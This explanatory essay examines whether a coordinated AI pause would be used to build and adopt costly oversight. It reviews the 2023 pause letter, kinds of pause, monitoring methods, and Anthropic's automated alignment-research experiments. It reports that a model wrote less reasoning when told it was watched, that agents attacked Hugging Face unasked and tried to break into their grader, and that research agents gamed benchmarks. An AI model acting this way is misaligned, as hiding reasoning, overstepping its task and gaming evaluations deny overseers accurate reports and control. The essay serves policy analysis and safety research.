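# Would a coordinated AI pause be used to develop and adopt costly oversight?

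## What are a coordinated pause and costly oversight?

In a coordinated AI pause, several competing companies or countries stop training AI systems above some level of capability or computing power at the same time. Supporters have argued for one since at least 2023, mostly on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to supervise systems much more capable than people, and that finding out takes time. Costly oversight is supervision of an AI system that requires computing power or expert hours, delays work by weeks, or reduces the system's capability, so a competitor could gain an advantage by skipping it. Much of the case for a pause depends on the expectation that companies would use the time to develop such oversight and then adopt it despite these disadvantages.

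### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build these models in roughly three steps.

The first step is pretraining. The company feeds an enormous body of text and code to a very large network and adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress on this step as the best guide to how AI is advancing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI tracks this progress by log-perplexity, which is the average, over text the model has not seen, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better. On the company's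 main test set, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI reports that large new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious beforehand that those abilities would appear at those scores.

The company then trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which it gives the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. This turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions, writes software and carries out long jobs by itself.

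Deployment is the use of the model, first inside the company, where it may help build its successor, and later by the public. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.

A pause could stop any of these steps, but most proposals leave the last one largely unrestricted. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT as they do now. Pretraining is the natural target because a big run has a definite start and needs a great many chips in one place. But a ban on large pretraining runs alone would still let companies apply more reinforcement learning to the models they already have. Even with a cap on computing power, they could find methods that get more out of the same chips. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes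 a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, who thinks such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the current speed-up in AI research.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers a blunter rule for closing those gaps. A government could require companies to spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, which would leave none for training of any kind. A milder option in the paper would let companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, for their own AI research. This would not stop any training run, but it would slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

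### Kinds of pause

People who argue about "a pause" often mean different things by it. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the subject among forecasters, activists and others who all thought AI dangerous. Scott Alexander summarised it in *Pause For Thought* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. One participant, David Manheim, was most surprised by how misleading the terms were. He thought many opponents were opposing something that supporters had not suggested.

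Most of the confusion about what a pause means comes from four choices. A pause can last for a fixed term, until a condition is met, or indefinitely. It can cover only training runs above some size or all research that makes models more capable. One company or many can take part, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

The most basic combination is Alexander's simple pause, in which somebody asks AI companies to stop for about six months. The signatories of a well-known open letter that year had asked for this, but the organisers of the debate could not find anyone to defend it. Companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might have stopped nothing. Chips would keep improving during the pause, which could cause a sudden jump in AI progress when it ended. The companies most worried about safety would also be the most likely to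 comply, and so to lose ground.

A surgical pause is a short pause timed to do the most good. Alexander would time it right before dangerous AI arrives, because researchers on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. Its length depends on the leader's margin: if the nearest hostile rival is two years behind, the leader can pause for just under two years and still be ahead. A single company could do this without anyone else's agreement. But perhaps nobody will know how close the danger is or how big the lead is.

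Under a regulatory pause, development waits until a government has set up an agency to examine new frontier models, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Manheim favoured a version that would let small models through with little scrutiny. Alexander's argument for a regulatory pause is that regulators tend to err by blocking good things along with bad ones, which someone who thinks AI could kill everybody might accept. He also describes a total stop, favoured by people who expect advanced AI to deceive any regulator, and doubts that it could last more than a few decades.

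The usual word in 2026 is pacing. Lifland and colleagues define it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear within a jurisdiction. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He said this does not mean halting training. His version is closest to the regulatory pause because an outside check governs the speed, but it has no initial stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

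The distinction is less firm than that sounds. Lifland and colleagues put an outright temporary pause first among their pacing options. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the second essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. That is a pause in the ordinary sense, though only of one step at one company.

| Proposal or case | How long | What stops | Who takes part | Legally binding |
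|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Six months or somewhat more | Training above roughly GPT-4's level | All leading companies | No |
| Surgical pause | As long as the leader's margin allows | Training of the next, possibly dangerous models | One leading company, or more | Not necessarily |
| Regulatory pause | Until a regulator is ready | New frontier models | All companies in participating countries | Yes |
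| Total stop | Indefinitely | All work towards stronger AI | Ideally every country | Yes |
| Temporary pause in Lifland and colleagues | Until finer rules are ready | Any gain in frontier capability, including in-house | All US companies | Yes |
| Anthropic's delay, late 2026 | At least six weeks | Pretraining of one model | One company | No |

A pause counts as coordinated only if several competitors observe it together, which rules out the last row of the table and a surgical pause by one competitor alone.

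### What oversight costs

People ordinarily supervise a model by reading its answers and judging them. This fails when an answer is a proof few mathematicians can follow, or more code than anyone has time to read. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves.

In one such method, debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a human judge, each pointing out flaws in the other's case. The judge need not be able to solve the problem. The hope is that people can recognise a bad step once an opponent points it out, even if they would never have found it alone. Debate takes extra computing power, because the models must produce several rounds of argument for every answer, and it takes judges' time. If a company wanted verdicts on a thousand answers a day and each took a judge fifteen minutes, the judging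 would take 250 hours, a full day's work for about thirty people. Judging one answer in fifty would take only five hours but leave the other forty-nine unexamined, so a company could use debate while checking very few of its answers with it.

Chain-of-thought monitoring looks cheaper. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of bad intentions or mistakes. This takes some computing power, and staff must follow up on whatever is flagged. The larger sacrifice may be in capability, because a training method might make a model more able while making its written reasoning shorter or harder to follow. A company that wants to keep reading the reasoning would have to reject that method, or at least stop to check it. According to Mathur, Anthropic says it now assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and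 monitorability before using them in training. Even with these sacrifices, monitoring may not keep working. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's model Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it.

Embedded evaluators fit the term only loosely, because they supervise the company as much as the model. They are outside assessors with much the same access as the company's own staff. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The case for embedding them is that testing the finished model comes too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.

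Oversight here requires staff. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Apollo Research, another evaluator, is placing six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is equivalent to two years of one specialist's time. Companies must also share secrets, which seems to concern them more. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take more of them on trust. If a company must also wait for evaluators to approve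 a training run, its work is delayed.

Alignment tax is a broader term for the extra cost of building a safe system compared with the cheapest system of the same capability. It consists of the cost of oversight and the cost of safer training methods. In an example from Lifland and colleagues, safer algorithms are ten times less efficient, so a company using them would need ten units of computing power where a rival using less safe ones needed one. Its tax would be nine units. If every company used the safer algorithms, none would fall behind the others because of the tax, which is the main attraction of coordinating.

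### From a pause to oversight in use

The argument that a pause would lead to better oversight depends on three steps. The pause has to give researchers time they would not otherwise have had, researchers have to use that time to develop better methods, and companies have to adopt those methods and keep them once the pause ends and competition resumes. If each step had a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about one in three. A pause might still be worth having for other reasons, such as time for political preparation.

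Most writing on the subject focuses on the early steps. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the premise that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity loses control or dies out unless restraint gives alignment research more time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Neither claim settles whether companies would use what the researchers found. Developing a method takes good ideas and suitable models to test them on, but adoption depends on incentives, and a company may decline a method that works because a rival is doing without it. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

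Embedded evaluation is an example of this gap. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-like access for outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, reports that METR's team had begun work there on those terms, so OpenAI had a working arrangement it could have copied. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors receive model checkpoints, source code and training data according to what each evaluation needs. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's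 internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is partial use at an early stage, and negotiations may explain some of the shortfall, but OpenAI did not need a new discovery to provide the access it had pledged.

In the opposite case, a company offers to accept limits for the sake of a method that nobody has yet. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Altman backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). A developer that reached the limit would have to stop there until the research met the milestone, which could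 take a long time, and Pachocki himself doubts that work on monitoring will keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining. However, he proposed the limits for the whole industry, and a company can more easily offer to stop when its rivals would have to stop as well.

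## What did the 2023 open letter ask for, and what followed?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known call for a coordinated pause on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting a few outsiders, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute invited signatures.

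### The terms

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models, and most AI research would continue. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors.

The institute also wanted AI companies and independent experts to use the time to jointly "develop and implement" shared safety protocols for designing and building advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The plan therefore covered both developing and adopting oversight, but it contained almost nothing about how researchers would develop it or why companies would adopt it. The institute's requests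 to policymakers included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

The Future of Life Institute's letter called on companies to arrange the pause themselves, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not do so quickly. It did not name a government, a law or a body that would check compliance. On the first day of press coverage, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter contained no definition of a model's power and no method of verification. Two days later, the institute partly answered this criticism in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested measuring power by the total computation in a training run, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no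 number.

The letter was also vague about how the pause would end. According to the letter, developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Read strictly, that is a condition developers must meet before they resume. But the only definite term in the letter was six months, and nobody had spelled out what companies should do if the protocols weren't ready by then.

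### Who signed, and what they wanted

Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The total passed 30,000 by September, and the institute's page now lists 31,810. The institute said that more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors had signed. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed, as did the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Engineers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were also on the list, according to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*. The early list was unreliable because people added false names before the institute had a proper check in place.

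Signing the letter was weak evidence that someone wanted the six-month pause it asked for. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, received replies from 37 and spoke with 21 of them. This was an MIT student project without peer review, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Still, the replies were lukewarm about the pause, and almost nobody had signed with much hope of getting one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons.

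Some people signed the letter to influence AI developers. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it gave "some cover to companies for being cautious" and believed that companies had slowed a little as a result, though he admitted that nobody could know. Alan Winfield hoped to reach regulators, since he expected a thousand signatures to achieve nothing by themselves. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Only a few gave reasons close to the argument that a pause would give time for better oversight. One was Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, who wanted humanity to have more time to prepare.

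The psychologist Gary Marcus signed the letter but wanted something quite different from what it asked for. He told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He favoured a moratorium on deployment, under which companies could have kept training whatever they liked but would not have released a system to something like a hundred million people until they had a good safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Astral Codex Ten described the letter as a watered-down compromise between different positions, which people signed to show support for one or another of them.

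### Why six months looked too short

Within two months of the letter, testimony from OpenAI, the company that mattered most, directly supported the objection that a six-month pause might stop nothing. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman whether he would pause. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, which misprints the answer as part of Hawley's question.

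The letter's six months would have ended on 22 September, and Altman's statement covered the period to mid-November. So from May at the latest, OpenAI could have kept to the letter's main term without changing its plans. The letter would also have let rivals with models weaker than GPT-4 keep training until they caught up with it. Altman did not explain the delay or present it as a pause for safety. Marcus, in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, guessed that early tests had disappointed OpenAI and that it did not want to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on a run before it had better ideas. If he was right, OpenAI put off the run for commercial reasons.

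Six months was also short for the work the institute had in mind. Altman testified that OpenAI had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. Competing companies were unlikely to agree on common protocols, arrange outside audits and put the whole system into use in the time one company took to prepare one finished model for release. The institute acknowledged that its proposed governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and defended the pause as a way to channel political will towards them. Yet it also told people who feared that other countries would catch up that six months was too short for that. A pause that short was probably also too short to put the proposed oversight in place.

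Altman had a different objection to the letter. He thought its frame was wrong because what mattered was audits, safety standards that a model must pass before training, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He asked whether companies that stopped for six months would then stop for another six. He wanted standards and "Not a calendar clock pause". This is a fair criticism of a pause with a date and no clear test for ending it. His position also suited OpenAI, since he proposed to build on standards the company had already written for GPT-4 and saw no reason yet to hold off training a successor.

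Other critics doubted that a pause was feasible or would address the right problem. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, called the proposal a terrible idea. He saw no realistic way to make it work without government enforcement, which he thought would be bad policy. Emily Bender, a linguist whose paper on the dangers of large language models is the first one cited in the letter's footnotes, argued that the harm came from concentrated power and damage to the information people rely on, not from AI being too powerful. People who agreed with her would have wanted quite different protocols from people worried about losing control of a future system. In 2026, Amodei judged that a pause had made little sense in 2023.

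### What companies and governments did instead

No company declared a pause. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards models stronger than GPT-4. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which executives felt unable to stop alone. The institute had hoped a joint commitment would relieve that pressure, but the letter gave no company any assurance that the others would stop. Gizmodo's *Everything That's Happened in AI Since Open Letter* (2023) concludes that the pause "was more like a firing gun" and describes Meta and Amazon moving resources into the race in the months after the letter.

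There was more activity on oversight, but some of it had started well before the letter. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and legislators were still negotiating it. The US standards agency NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, already had principles on the ethics of AI. Anthropic had also already written a statement on AI safety, which its spokesman pointed Kahn to when he asked for the company's response to the letter.

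Several other steps came after the letter:

- In May, the Senate held the hearing at which Altman and Marcus both supported a new federal agency to license powerful AI systems. Senators later put forward a bipartisan licensing proposal, and a bill in the House would have created a commission on AI.
- In July, seven leading companies gave the White House voluntary commitments, which included testing their models for dangers before release and letting outsiders take part in the testing. The same month OpenAI pledged a share of its computing power to alignment research.
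- In September, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and a pause in training if the safeguards fell behind.
- The British government prepared the first international AI Safety Summit for 1 and 2 November and invited China, as the institute had urged.

It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The clearest signs of its influence are small. The institute reported that UNESCO had used the letter to press its member states to act on the existing principles, and Hawley asked the witnesses about it directly. Marcus gives it "some credit" for the new attention to AI policy, but he signed it and is not a neutral judge. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn politicians' attention without the letter. At the May hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about a polling place and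 getting a false address, and Altman remarked near the end that the discussion had mostly concerned current risks. The summit and the voluntary commitments responded to the same surge of interest, so their dates alone are not enough to show that the letter caused them. It seems reasonable to credit the letter with making a slowdown a respectable subject, and perhaps with hastening some meetings. There is much less reason to credit it with Anthropic's policy or the EU's law.

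None of these measures amounted to the protocols in the letter. The White House commitments came closest, because they applied to several competitors at once and included outside testing. But they were not law, and Marcus objected that companies could still do as they pleased. Each company also decided how to carry out its own promises.

### The institute's own reviews

The Future of Life Institute looked back at the letter twice, and its account of the companies was bleak both times. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the EU law, congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and polls showing public concern. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that companies admitted a pause might be needed but would not say when or how one might happen. By then the institute was asking for laws more than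 for restraint. It wanted registration of large concentrations of computing power, audits, and licences that developers could get only by proving their systems safe. In a statement for the same review, Marcus complained that there had been much talk and many photo opportunities but no new laws. Tegmark was more positive. According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, he considered the letter a success despite the lack of a pause, because worry about AI had become mainstream.

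A year after the letter's publication, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, could point to further government action. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. But Aguirre wrote that the companies had "if anything" sped up and that the most powerful systems remained largely ungoverned. His list of remaining tasks included shared safety protocols audited by independent outside experts, which had been the main task for the proposed six-month pause. He concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety on the companies.

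His conclusion fits the evidence on whether a public appeal can produce a pause. The letter had tens of thousands of signatures and wide press coverage, but no means of enforcement, and no company stopped because of it. Nobody can tell from 2023 how companies would have used a pause, because none took place. That year's commitments and policies came from companies that were still competing, so they are better evidence of how much oversight companies will promise without a pause. A pause would have to produce more oversight than that to be justified on these grounds.

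## Can oversight research advance while capabilities are held still?

The organisers of the 2023 letter did not explain how researchers would make progress on oversight during a pause. Later that year, in the debate that Ben West hosted, the machine learning researcher Nora Belrose argued that they would make very little. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), she predicted a "winter" for alignment research, which includes scalable oversight. Her argument rests on claims about how researchers learn, and much of what has happened since 2023 is relevant to those claims.

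### Why Belrose expected a winter

Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and look again. Belrose thinks alignment works the same way and that a pause would interrupt this process, because researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models. She thought people could already align GPT-4 pretty well. Users could still trick it into harmful answers with jailbreaks, but she counted that as a lack of robustness, since a loyal human assistant can be tricked too. Apart from jailbreaks, she found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, so in her view researchers would have spent the pause on a nearly solved problem.

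The best reply is that researchers could keep working on existing models during a pause in training, and they were far from finished with them. Three years and several model generations later, companies still have plenty to fix. Anthropic tested its released model Claude Opus 4.8 on ten kinds of alignment failure and found that its safety training had closed 72% of the gap between an early version's score and a perfect one. Some of the ten, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), are alignment problems even by Belrose's strict definition. She could answer that researchers learned to measure many of these failures only by working with models stronger than GPT-4. That may well be true, and it would make a pause at GPT-4's level look worse than a pause today.

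Belrose also argued that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable". Her main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This made chatbots both safer and far more useful. If most good alignment work is like this, she reasoned, it may not flourish while capability research is on hold. She also expected governments to require approval for safety research that might make models more capable, which would slow that research much as she thinks drug regulators slow medical research.

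This objection is weak against a pause that covers only large pretraining runs, because companies apply human feedback to models they have already pretrained and could continue that work. It is much stronger against a ban on everything that makes models more capable, because a regulator would have to judge whether each safety experiment was also a capability experiment. Supporters of a pause therefore have to choose between a narrow pause, which lets capabilities keep growing by other routes, and one broad enough to hold capabilities still, which would stop some of the safety research it was meant to make time for.

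Her historical evidence comes from what she calls the last "pause", the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose model to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments in reinforcement learning. Belrose says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed, and that most people now see Stuart Russell's research programme on "assistance games", begun in 2016, as largely irrelevant to modern AI.

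But a pause would differ from the years before 2020, when capabilities were still advancing and nobody had built strong models. Researchers in a pause would have the strongest models yet built and more time to examine them. The early years also produced more than Belrose suggests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which reported experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, is the basis of her own main example of progress. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. The 2017 method went from toy experiments to standard industry practice, but only after large language models existed. The history therefore supports a narrower version of her claim, that researchers can have good ideas without strong models but can't find out which ones are good.

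The early theorists' failure is also weak evidence about how hard the problem is. If alignment is very hard, that could explain why their approach failed, and today's could fail too.

Belrose concluded that progress would stall in a pause and that false but plausible theories would become orthodoxy, because nobody would have the evidence to refute them. She allowed that researchers would do some good work. She also said that even a pause that helped alignment research would probably be bad overall, for reasons unrelated to research, such as the danger of a tyrannical global enforcement body. In 2023, with GPT-4 as the best available model, it was reasonable to fear such a stall. Whether it is reasonable now depends mostly on how much researchers can still learn from existing models.

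### Is there enough to study now?

Dario Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023. In September 2026 he wrote that the question about a pause had always been "what would you do with the extra time?" He said the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or cheating, so trying to fix their alignment risks seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He draws the opposite conclusion for 2026, because he considers current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise.

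One of Amodei's examples is an incident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei mentions similar but milder incidents at other companies, including his own. GPT-4 could not have organised such behaviour, so nobody could have studied it in that model. Researchers can now examine the records, try to reproduce the behaviour and test whether a monitor would have caught it.

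Amodei also answered his own question. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he named four uses for the time:

- Operational excellence, which means repairing weaknesses in monitoring, in the sealed environments where companies test models, and in how they manage data and training.
- Alignment research, to keep models safe as they become more capable.
- Interpretability, which seeks to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. Current methods are still limited.
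- Testing and evaluation, because powerful models may evade the tests that companies use now.

The operational work needs hardly any new science. Companies could do it without a pause if they assigned enough people to it, so slower competition would help mainly by reducing what companies lose by the delay. Interpretability and better tests are closer to what Belrose had in mind, because researchers must try a method on real models to learn whether it works. Amodei's list shows that they have enough to test methods on for some time. But nobody can know whether today's failures resemble the ones that will matter most. In 2029, the bacteria comparison could apply again, this time to the agents of 2026.

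The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, doubts that a short delay is enough. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and in his second essay that the right choices could make it very small. Lifland (2026) replied on 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He does not think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up the research. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a long enough slowdown probably needs an international agreement.

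Part of this disagreement is about the goal. Amodei promised a large reduction in risk from a year or two of work, but reaching Lifland's high confidence could still take many more years. The two do differ on whether a slowdown in the United States could be enough, although Lifland admits that he is inferring Amodei's view from an essay that never states it outright. Neither offers a calculation for his number of years. Such a calculation would need an estimate of how much each month of research lowers the risk, which would depend on what is slowing the research down.

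### What slows oversight research

A pause most directly relieves the shortage of calendar time. Some experiments must run in sequence, because researchers need the result of one to design the next. If each round of testing and repairing a new monitoring method takes two months, and the method needs six rounds before it works, the process takes a year. More computers would shorten it only if computing were the slow part of each round. A pause gives researchers more time only if it delays the next model, and stopping one step while the rest of the research continues may not delay it by much. In Lifland's modelling, the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is two or three days.

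Researchers are also scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, so work on well-defined problems takes time from vaguer and riskier ones. A pause would not create new researchers, but a company that had cancelled a big training run could move some of its engineers to oversight, and many of them would have useful skills. It might just as well move them to products, depending on its plans or on conditions attached to the pause.

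A cancelled training run also frees computing power, but whether oversight researchers could use it depends heavily on the rules of the pause. The rule that Lifland and colleagues suggested, which reserves all computing power for customers, would suit oversight research particularly badly because it would also stop companies from training the small experimental models on which researchers test safety methods. A government that wanted this research would have to write an exception for it and then check that companies were not using the exception for something else.

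Ideas are harder to plan for, because a pause gives people time to have them but doesn't guarantee that they will. A pause also doesn't supply models that show the problem researchers want to solve. If agents begin to hide their intentions well only at some higher level of capability, researchers working during a pause below that level would have to guess what the hiding will look like, or train a weaker model to imitate it. This part of Belrose's argument has held up best.

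So the case for a pause is strongest when researchers already have models that misbehave in the relevant way, have ideas worth testing, and mainly lack time. The evidence from 2026 also suggests that AI systems could ease the shortage of researchers, which would allow more oversight research in a pause of a given length.

### Can AI systems do the research?

Three experiments published by Anthropic used its own models as alignment researchers. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that, with little human help, reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreak failures in language models. The other two compared AI agents directly with people.

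Wen and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns a task from a weaker model's error-prone labels. This setting imitates people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The researchers scored each method on a scale where 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

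Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the April announcement of this work, presents it as a way to advance scalable oversight. But the models were very small by current standards, with about half a billion and four billion weights. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to Anthropic's production system and its much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had drawn too weak a signal from the larger model and had not tried richer ways to do it. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

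The agents also cheated, using tricks that have nothing to do with supervising a stronger model. When asked to tell correct mathematical answers from wrong ones, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. On programming problems, they worked out which language model had written each solution and used that to guess whether it was correct.

Anthropic ran a larger experiment in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix:

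- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success and ignores what the user wanted
- concealing uncertainty

For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. Each agent then had about half an hour on one high-end chip to train the model. An evaluator scored the result and posted it for all five agents to see, and each agent tried again.

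Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result on three to five safety benchmarks. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which heavily penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability. They also kept one safety benchmark per problem hidden from the agents and tested the best methods with Petri, a tool that conducts long adversarial conversations with a model.

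Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents improved the scores on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The leading method for each problem also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The agents made small models considerably safer while leaving their general ability roughly unchanged, which helps answer Belrose's claim that alignment and capability are hard to separate. However, the agents were themselves frontier models, so a pause in 2023 would have frozen the field before such researchers existed.

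The agents' lead over people in the paper is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave each up to eight hours to devise a method. This produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the six people who worked on it. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person had a good idea despite the low human average.

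The people also had a much harder task, because they submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try, fail and adjust. The agents' best method on each problem was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how well the method works. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that passed the ability tests scored above zero. The geometric mean probably explains some of this, since an untested idea that fails on just one benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison between people and AI. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

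The cost gap is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid the human researchers. The computing needs were also small, since more than 150 half-hour training runs on deception come to about 75 hours on a single chip, not counting the tests. For this kind of work, a company would not need a pause to free up computers or find more staff. It would need good benchmarks, which people have to build. Wen and colleagues also think the shortage is moving from researchers who can propose and run experiments to tests that agents can optimise without learning to game them.

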